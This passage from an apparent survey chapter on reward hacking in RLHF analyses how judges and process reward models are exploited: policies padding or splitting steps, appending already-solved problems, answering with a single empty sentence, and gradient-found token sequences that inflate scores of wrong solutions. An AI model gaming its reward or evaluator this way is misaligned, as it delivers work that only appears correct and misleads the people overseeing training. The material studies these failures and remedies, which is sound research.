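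Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting near-empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but it was also nearly useless as a judge. Error rates were higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%.

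The judge did better when it was given only the answer and the reference to compare, without the question. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the error rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, it fell only from 62% to 50%.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy changes the training data. They had a language model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and it agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers as often as before. An earlier judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case, so most of the improvement in the average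 came from those examples, while the fragments mattered more for the worst case.

However, the ten test responses were fixed, while a policy in training keeps trying new ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a more elaborate exploit of a generative reward model, in which the policies learned to append an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that problem instead of the assigned one. Training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The exploit appeared when the response format was unrestricted, and the remedy was to allow only one marked answer with nothing after it.

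### A reward head that also reads the policy

A scorer can also use information that isn't in the text. Huang and colleagues, who reported the apologizing policy, propose R2M, a reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input along with its response. They start from the observation that these states already carry information about preferences. In the policy's deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

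R2M starts from an ordinary explicit reward model with final hidden state $h$. A cross-attention layer then uses $h$ to look up relevant information in the policy's hidden states, one for each token, and combines what it finds into a second vector, $\hat h$. The linear head scores a mixture of the two:

$$h_{\mathrm{fin}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat h + \omega_t\,h, \qquad \omega_t = \max\!\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T},\ \Omega\Big)$$

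Here $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Omega$ is a minimum weight for the original hidden state. At first the score depends almost entirely on $h$, and the policy's hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. The same text can therefore receive different scores at different stages.

After each policy update, R2M briefly trains the cross-attention layer and the head while the backbone stays frozen. This training uses no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the response it scored highest as chosen and the one it scored lowest as rejected. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between nearly equal scores.

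R2M improved every policy that Huang and colleagues tested it on. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. In summarization, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run.

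Some of the controls suggest that the policy's hidden states helped. Replacing them with random noise reduced the Llama model's win rate to 26.4%, below the result without R2M. Adding the cross-attention layer without training it gave 27.4%. Retraining only the head, on the reward model's own labels, gave 31.8%. None of these controls gave the same cross-attention layer the reward model's own hidden states for each token, so part of the gain may come from a more powerful head.

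Training on the reward model's own rankings could also reinforce its errors. If the model already overrates apologies, the most apologetic response in a group may become the next "chosen" example. In summarization, retraining only the head on these rankings lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M also used self-generated labels and still improved, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether it corrected the preference for apologies they described.

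The R2M paper concludes that R2M makes the reward model harder to exploit, because the policy moved further from the reference policy and still won more comparisons. Its main results include win rates after training and the learned reward during training, but not gold reward at matched KL. R2M may have delayed the point at which quality starts to fall, or it may have improved the policy from the start without moving that point.

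## Rewards built up from tokens or reasoning steps

The reward models described so far return one number for a finished response. Another design scores parts of the response, such as tokens, sentences or solution steps, and combines those scores into one. A process reward model does this for reasoning steps. Its builders have to choose an aggregation rule, such as a sum or a minimum, and each common rule can be exploited in a different way.

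### Local scores and aggregation rules

For a solution with steps $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the factorized reward is

$$R(x,y) = A(s_1,\dots,s_n), \qquad s_k = f(x, z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

where $f$ is the process reward model and $A$ is the aggregation rule. The main argument for this form is that one step of algebra is easier to judge than a whole proof. A 20-step solution also supplies 20 labels instead of one, and a model that recognizes a valid substitution in one problem can probably recognize it in another. A policy that fooled the model at one step would still have to get past it at all the others.

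The argument against summing step scores is that each added step gives the policy another way to collect reward. If each score is within $e$ of its true value, the mean and the minimum are also within $e$ of their true values. But the error of the sum can reach $ne$ over $n$ steps, and the policy can raise that limit by writing more steps.

The table compares a ten-step solution whose steps each score 0.9 with a three-step solution whose steps each score 0.95. The last column assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that adding a step does not change the scores of the others.

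| Rule | Ten steps at 0.9 | Three steps at 0.95 | When an extra step raises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 2.85 | Whenever it scores above 0 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | When it scores above the current mean |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.86 | Never |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | Never |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The ten-step solution then has a 35% chance of being correct and the three-step solution has an 86% chance, but the ten-step solution's sum is more than three times as high.

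When a solution contains a bad step, padding can raise the mean step score. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1 average 0.67, and adding ten filler steps at 0.95 raises the mean to 0.88, while the minimum stays at 0.1.

The sum favours long solutions only because all the scores are positive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, which is never above zero. Ten steps at 0.9 then total −1.05 and three steps at 0.95 total −0.15, so the shorter solution scores higher. This sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. Both favour short solutions, and a solution with no steps gets the best possible score. Merging steps can also raise the score. If the policy writes its ten steps as one and the model still gives that step 0.9, the product rises from 0.35 to 0.9.

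### Padding, splitting and merging in practice

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that the policy padded its solutions when they rewarded it with the sum of step scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. It solved 24.9% of the MATH test set before training and 30.6% after training with rewards only for correct final answers. When they added the scores of a process reward model, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The policy had learned to write many short steps, some containing a single word or an emoji. In one example, meaningless steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many that the total return reached 146.

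The way they labelled steps may have contributed. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. A filler step after a sound beginning easily passes this test because it doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip replaces each score with $\min(s_k - \eta,\, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so no step's reward exceeds zero. Delta gives step $k$ the difference $s_k - s_{k+1}$. The last step gets zero and the one before it keeps its full score, so the rewards sum to $s_1$ regardless of the number of steps. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The remedies stopped the collapse, but adding the process reward model improved accuracy by less than one point over correct-answer rewards alone. Two simpler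 fixes, a constant penalty per step and normalization by length, could still give an artificially padded solution a higher reward than the correct one.

Policies can also exploit an average by splitting steps. In one *ScalePRM* experiment, 40% of the reward was the fraction of steps that a generative process reward model marked correct, and the other 60% was its final verdict on the solution. A solution with one wrong step out of four earns 0.30 from the first part. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nineteen, it earns 0.38 with the same mistake. The policy did learn to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four rewards tested.

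Another of the four rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. Each token is credited with the scores of its own step and all later ones. In a solution with ten correct steps, tokens in the first step receive 1.0 and tokens in the last receive 0.1, whereas every token receives 1.0 if the solution is a single correct step.

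Training with only the final verdict and checks on the response format was stable and gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks. The best result, 44.0%, came from a rule that used the step verdicts only to avoid punishing correct steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. Policies inflated the step count under this rule too when there was no penalty on extra steps.

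Rewarding useful intermediate steps can lead an agent to overdo them and leave the task unfinished. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received process rewards for steps such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After 30 updates, its process reward was still rising but its outcome reward was falling. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone.

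*Cliff* (2026) calculates how much credit a wrong solution can safely receive for the tokens before its first mistake. Let $A$ be the credit for each token of a correct solution, $b$ a baseline subtracted from every token, and $\lambda$ the fraction of $A$ that tokens before a mistake receive. A correct solution of typical length $L_{\mathrm{cor}}$ outranks every wrong one, up to the maximum length $L_{\max}$, if

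$$L_{\max}(\lambda A - b) < L_{\mathrm{cor}}(A - b)$$

With $A = 1$, $b = 0.05$, a typical length of 300 tokens and a maximum of 1,000, a correct solution of typical length earns 285. A wrong solution whose mistake comes at the very end earns up to 250 if $\lambda = 0.3$, but 350 if $\lambda = 0.4$. Even at 0.3, each extra token before the mistake earns 0.25. Removing the incentive to add tokens requires $\lambda \le b/A$, here 0.05, and the main experiments set $\lambda$ to zero. Setting it to zero also removes the reward for real progress in a solution that fails later, which is much of the reason for scoring steps.

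There is less evidence on products. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a check of the final answer with a bonus for brevity, using fixed rules and no learned reward model. Multiplying the two gave an average accuracy of 82.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 80.8% for adding them. The comparison provides little evidence about reward hacking, because neither version gave wrong answers a brevity bonus. The product differed mainly in giving no reward to correct answers longer than the median.

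### The minimum in place of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute most of the reward hacking seen with process reward models to summing step scores. They note that developers usually rate a solution by its worst step in best-of-n selection, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds up the scores. The return for step $t$ is $\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score for step $i$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later scores count for less. Without discounting, if scores can reach 1, a solution's return can be as large as its number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score.

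Their method trains the policy to raise the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. To get this from ordinary training code, they replace each score with

$$s_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_k$$

and then add up the new scores as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all other scores vanish. The table shows both kinds of return, with $\gamma = 1$, for an invented solution that contains an arithmetic error.

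| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Sets up the equation | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Makes an arithmetic error | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Continues from the error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives the planning step the largest return and gives the error a positive one, even though the solution is wrong. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real training example with three thinking steps and six solution steps, some of which were wrong. Summing made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. Many such updates teach the policy to think about problems without solving them. Taking the minimum made every step in the example less likely and reduced the probability of the first wrong step the most.

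At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the transform only approximates a minimum. Suppose a solution has one step, which scores 0.5, and the policy adds 100 filler steps that score 0.95. Each filler step has about 1% of the original step's weight, but together they slightly outweigh it and raise the total from 0.5 to 0.74. Ten filler steps would raise it only to 0.54.

To test the method, they trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K, which has about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematics solutions. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table below gives the average accuracy of the best checkpoint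 from each run. For the runs in the last column, a tenth of the problems also had a checkable answer.

| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards (minimum) | Checked answers only | Process rewards and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone therefore did about as well as checked answers, and they needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The 53.3% depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The three methods averaged 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0% on the other four benchmarks with that starting model. With the other two starting models, the combined method still led by about three points without AMC23.

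The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run with process rewards alone, true accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. The policy had begun to give either a polite phrase unrelated to the problem or an empty response. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for an opening phrase cannot depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone, and they consider it inevitable with the current design of these models. Their solution was to include some checked answers.

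Choices outside the reward model mattered too. In one variant, training subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step. This penalized solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write one very long step. In another run, which used an answer checker and doubled process rewards, the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates. Counting detected repetition as a wrong answer did not help much, because the policy found kinds of repetition the detector missed.

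### Attacks on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three open process reward models under increasing pressure. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last step's score serves as the score of the solution. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score instead.

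They first edited solutions or questions without any optimization. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered scores by an average of 0.85 for the Qwen model and 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Deleting the question lowered them by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively.

Next, the researchers used the models' gradients to search for short sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. They optimized each sequence on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tested it on eight from AIME 2025. The table shows the average scores for sequences of 100 tokens.

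| Reward model | Rule | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Last step | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | Last step | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | Minimum | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

A single sequence made the smallest model rate wrong solutions as almost certainly right, including solutions the sequence had not been optimized on. The larger Skywork model was much more resistant. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected the Qwen model, since raising one step's score does not raise the overall reward if another step's score stays low.

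The experiment can't separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effects of other differences between the models. The researchers placed the tokens before the solution for the Qwen model, because text after a wrong step can't change that step's score, but after the solution for the Skywork models. The models also differ in their training labels. The search left the Qwen model's score well below its starting point, so it didn't find even a harmless sequence, and a failed search doesn't show that a successful attack is impossible.

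The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the policy quickly learned to exploit the reward. With the Qwen model as the reward, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy gave the same one-sentence reply to every problem, announcing a step-by-step solution and then stopping. That sentence made no mathematical claim, so it contained no mistake, and because it was the only step, its score was also the minimum. Taking the minimum therefore protects against added material but not against omitting the solution. The runs in *Stop Summation* that relied on process rewards alone failed in the same way.

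With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since few answers were correct. AIME problems are also very hard for a policy of this size, so accuracy had little room to rise even with a perfect reward.

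### Scores for unfinished responses

Scoring every token or step means scoring unfinished responses. An ordinary reward model isn't trained to do this, but some methods use it that way to save the compute that reinforcement learning would take. They don't change the language model's weights. Instead, they score each candidate for the next token by its log probability plus a multiple of the reward for the text up to and including that token, and use these scores to choose one.

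Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses does not constrain the scores of partial responses. The loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so a model can fit the preference data perfectly and still give partial responses any scores. In their example, a reward model gives zero to every partial response and the correct score to the finished one. A language model guided by these scores would behave exactly like the reference policy until the last token.

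A real network scores unfinished text with the same weights it uses for finished text, so its partial scores are not random. But they come from the network's inductive bias, and no training signal corrects them. A good answer that begins by describing a common mistake could get a very low partial score, and the guided model would then never finish it.

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on beginnings as well. For each length $i$, the loss compares the first $i$ tokens of the chosen response with the first $i$ tokens of the rejected one:

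$$\mathcal L_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c^{1:i}) - r(x,y_r^{1:i})\big)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the scores of two partial responses predicts how likely the response that starts with the first is to be preferred to the one that starts with the second. This guided generation method outperformed earlier ones and came close to ordinary reinforcement learning and DPO.

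Two limitations remain. An opening gets its label from the finished response, so a bad opening is labeled good if the rest of the response made up for it. The prediction is also based on how responses in the dataset continued, and an optimized policy may continue differently. If the policy received the partial score as its reward, it could exploit this difference by writing a promising opening and then stopping.

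### Free token rewards and fixed totals

An implicit reward model provides a score for every token without any step labels. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

PRIME, a method from 2025, trains this sum to predict whether the final answer is correct, then uses the individual terms as process rewards. The labels constrain only the sum, so how it is divided among the tokens depends in large part on the network's inductive bias, including the reliance on exact wording described in the previous section. Because probabilities sum to one, the rewards of the possible next tokens can't all be positive, but the policy can still choose tokens with positive rewards.

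PRIME also depends heavily on checked answers, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so its results are weak evidence of how well its token rewards would hold up alone. In their comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9%, between their own models trained with checked answers (48.3%) and with process rewards using the minimum (49.3%), but the training recipes differed.

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) adds similar token rewards to an ordinary reward model. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give its formula as

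$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \beta_3\,\mathbb 1[t=n]\,r(x,y)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. The first term rewards tokens that a DPO-trained model prefers, the second is the usual penalty for drift, and the third is the reward for the whole response. If the DPO model were exactly optimal for $r$, its token terms would add up to a multiple of $r$ plus a constant for the prompt, and they would only deliver the same reward earlier. Any error in the DPO model becomes extra reward that the policy can collect. If the DPO model makes each of 200 unnecessary tokens just 5% more likely than the reference policy does, those tokens earn $200\,\beta_1\log 1.05$, or about $9.8\,\beta_1$.

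Other methods keep the total fixed and change only where the reward arrives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, start from the score $R$ that an ordinary reward model gives the whole response. They divide it among the sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence:

$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R, \qquad r_{i,t} = c_{i,t}\,r_i, \qquad \sum_t c_{i,t} = 1$$

To find the sentence weights $u_i$, the method replaces each sentence with alternative versions, records how much $R$ changes, and converts these changes into shares with a bargaining formula. A small network learns the token weights $c_{i,t}$ during training. If the reward model gives a response 3 points, the token rewards add up to 3 whether the response has three sentences or ten. Padding therefore increases the total reward only if it raises the score of the whole response.

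Chen and colleagues trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that training was less stable at high learning rates when they divided the reward among tokens without first dividing it among sentences. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won 53% of comparisons against standard RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. It also reached a higher learned reward and moved further from the reference policy. The main experiments did not track gold reward during training, so they do not show whether the method delays overoptimization.

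Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The reward added at step $k$ is the change that step causes in $\Phi$, which can be any score for partial responses: $\Phi(z_{1:k}) - \Phi(z_{1:k-1})$. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, these rewards telescope to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. From step $k$ onward they total $-\Phi(z_{1:k-1})$, which step $k$ can't affect. A policy therefore gains nothing from these rewards by repeating a useless step, even if $\Phi$ badly overrates it.

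The Delta rule also telescopes, but it isn't potential-based shaping. Its rewards from step $k$ onward sum to $s_k$, the score of step $k$, so a policy can still gain by writing steps that the process reward model overrates. The rule only prevents the policy from also collecting the scores of many later steps.

Fixing the total removes the incentive to pad, but it also limits what these methods can do against overoptimization. They change the score of a whole response only by a constant for each prompt, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ stays the same. If the reward model overrates apologies, dividing its score better among the sentences may just help the policy learn faster to add apologies.

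### Rewards for denoising steps

Image generators called diffusion models also work in steps, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Reward models for images judge only the finished picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argue that ignoring the intermediate steps is a mismatch with the model's inductive bias and encourages overoptimization. Their method gives each step its own reward,

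$$\mathcal T(x_t,c) = R(x_0,c) - \hat R(x_t,c)$$

where $c$ is the text prompt, $x_0$ is the finished image, $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $\hat R$ is a small network that learns to predict the final reward from the noisy image.

They measured overoptimization by training on one reward model and evaluating the images with another. When they trained on a score for aesthetic quality, for example, they evaluated the images with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. At the same training reward, their method scored higher on the second reward model than two earlier methods, including on prompts not used in training. Images from the earlier methods tended to share the same style, background and lighting.

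Despite its name, the step reward does not judge the quality of a step. The policy chooses the next image $x_{t-1}$ only after it has $x_t$, so $\hat R(x_t,c)$ is a baseline that the choice can't affect. Subtracting such a baseline makes updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, because for any policy

$$\mathbb E_{x_{t-1}}\big[\hat R(x_t,c)\,\nabla\log\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big] = 0$$

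The method also updates the policy separately for each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per round of samples, compared with two in the earlier method DDPO. When Zhang and colleagues made DDPO update 100 times as well, its overoptimization got worse, so frequent updates don't explain the improvement. Periodically resetting the active neurons of the network that predicts the reward reduced overoptimization further, but resetting the inactive ones increased it. All of these changes affect how training reaches a high reward and leave the reward model that judges the finished image unchanged.

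## Sparse features, compressed representations and priors

An ordinary reward head can use any entry of the hidden state that predicts the labels, including entries that track apologies or length. Several methods narrow this choice without splitting the response into steps. Some limit how many features, or how much information about the response, can affect the score. Others start from a prior, an assumption about the reward that developers build in before training, such as how far apart two scores can plausibly be.

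### Rewards from non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the linear head with a set of factors that can add points to a score but never subtract them. Their Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model (BNRM) adapts an idea from topic modelling, which describes a document as a mixture of a few topics. The reward is

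$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

The activation $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in a response, while the global weight $\Phi_k$ is the same for all responses. The experiments use 1,024 factors. Ideally, each response activates only a few of them, which keeps different qualities separate. Misleading factors should also end up with global weights near zero.

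BNRM treats the activations and the weights as random variables. Their prior is a Gamma distribution with both parameters set to 1, which is the exponential distribution with mean 1. For each response, a layer on top of the backbone converts the hidden state into the shape $a$ and scale $\lambda$ of a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. A sample from it is

$$\theta = \lambda\,\big(-\log(1-u)\big)^{1/a}$$

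where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. All the randomness comes from $u$, so gradients can flow through $a$ and $\lambda$ into the backbone. The scale comes from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so a factor can be completely inactive for a given response. The global weights have Weibull distributions of their own.

Writing $q$ for these Weibull distributions and $p$ for the prior, training maximizes

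$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The other two penalize departures from the prior, with a strength $\eta$ of 0.00001 in the main experiments.

In this invented example, the three factors are counts of useful facts, numbered steps and apologies. Facts have a global weight of 1 and steps a weight of 0.5. The last two columns compare a large weight on apologies with a weight near zero.

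| Response | Facts | Steps | Apologies | Score, apology weight 1 | Score, apology weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.50 | 4.51 |
| Mostly apologies | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6.50 | 0.56 |
| Long list without facts | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Lowering the apology weight to 0.01 leaves that factor with almost no effect, and the good answer now scores well above the apologetic one. But the long list scores higher than both. Numbered steps often make an answer more useful, so fitting the data favors a positive weight on them, and a policy can then gain half a point for every extra step.

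### What limits a factor with a positive weight

BNRM's formula doesn't stop the policy from inflating such a factor, because the prior affects training but not scoring. If a policy produces a much larger activation than any training response did, the model multiplies it by the same weight and applies no penalty for its being unfamiliar. Many language models normalize their hidden states before the head, which bounds the activations, but this limits an ordinary linear head in the same way.

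Even with non-negative factors, BNRM can represent any reward that an ordinary head on the same backbone can, including one that only counts apologies. Adding a large enough constant to a linear reward $w^\top h + b$ keeps it positive for every possible hidden state, so a single non-negative factor can represent it. The constant cancels in every comparison.

The constraint gives the score a minimum, but a maximum would be more useful against overoptimization. A non-negative model can penalize padding only by adding fewer points, for example through a factor equal to $\max(0,\,50-L)$, where $L$ is again the number of unnecessary words. Once a response has 50 unnecessary words, this factor is zero and more padding brings no further penalty, while a factor that rewards length can keep growing.

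The prior does not push factors to zero either, because its mean is 1. For a Weibull distribution with shape 1 and mean activation $m$, the penalty $m - \log m - 1$ is zero at $m = 1$ and rises to 3.6 at $m = 0.01$, so it slightly discourages inactive factors. At $\eta = 0.00001$, a thousand such factors would add only 0.04 to the loss. Any sparsity must come mainly from the ReLU and the preference data.

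Even if a penalty favoured inactive factors, it could still select the wrong ones. In the apology example, both features fit the preferences equally well, but the six training responses contain 14 facts and only four apologies. A penalty on total activation would therefore favour the apology counter. Sparsity favours features that are usually absent, and a cue that a policy exploits may be rare before optimization.

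Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe some of BNRM's factors based on the responses that activated them most. They detail three of the 20 factors with the largest global weights. One activates on mishandled safety questions, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Another activates on very short answers, and the third on step-by-step instructions, whether or not they are correct. The balloon refusal had an activation of 0.97 and the factor's weight was 0.03, so this factor added only 0.03 points. But all three factors respond to style and have positive weights.

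The factors were only partly reproducible. Duan and colleagues sorted them into seven families, such as safety refusals and concise mathematical answers, and looked for the same families in two repeat runs, a run with another backbone and a run with other data. Four families appeared in every run. In the run with another backbone, factor 146 belonged to three families: shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and compliance with unsafe requests.

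Developers can instead choose the factors' meanings in advance. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts named qualities, such as correctness or safety, and then computes the score from those predictions alone. Developers can easily remove a concept or fix the sign of its weight. However, a policy can still exploit errors in how the model recognizes correctness, and it can sacrifice qualities missing from the list to raise the score, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

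### Compressing the hidden state

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information about a response can reach the score. They apply the information bottleneck, a general method for learning a representation that predicts a label while keeping as little as possible of the input. An encoder converts the hidden state into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of a short vector $s$. It then adds noise, and a small network $g$ computes the reward from the result:

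$$s = \mu(x,y) + \sigma(x,y)\,\epsilon, \qquad r(x,y) = g(s)$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) + \alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}_c + \mathrm{KL}_r\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_c$ and $\mathrm{KL}_r$ measure how far the distributions of $s$ for the chosen and rejected responses are from standard normal noise. Each entry contributes

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

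An entry with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ carries no information and has no KL penalty. One with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss when $\alpha = 0.1$. Training keeps such an entry only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.23.

The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, but it can keep a misleading cue that does. The apology example shows that compression can even favour such a cue. Suppose the encoder has one entry for $s$ and computes $\mu$ as a weighted sum of facts and apologies plus a constant. Within each of the three pairs, the difference between the responses is the same for both features. But the fact count also varies from prompt to prompt, and representing that variation uses capacity without improving any comparison. Excluding the noise's contribution, which is the same either way, encoding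 facts takes 0.61 nats per response and encoding apologies takes 0.28.

The mixture with the lowest penalty that produces the same differences is $\tfrac18\times\text{facts} + \tfrac78\times\text{apologies}$. It gives the response with six apologies 5.25 points and the good answer 1.38, a much larger error than the ordinary linear head made with equal weights. An encoder that could subtract each prompt's average would avoid this bias, but nothing would make it favor facts over apologies.

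*GRM*, the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), preserves information where InfoRM discards it. It keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head and trains both on the same hidden states:

$$\mathcal L = (1-a)\,\mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + a\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

where $a$ balances the two losses. The text loss can be ordinary imitation of the chosen responses or a form of DPO. The aim is to stop the short training on preferences from distorting features that the backbone learned in pretraining.

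GRM changes which reward function training selects, but not the class of functions it selects from. It may also preserve biases in the pretrained features, as the "love" and "freedom" comparison suggested.

### Ranking accuracy

Duan and colleagues compared all three methods with an ordinary reward model. They trained each on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of general preference data, using Google's Gemma 2B as the backbone. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on three outside benchmarks. The GRM row is for the version that imitates chosen responses.

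| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
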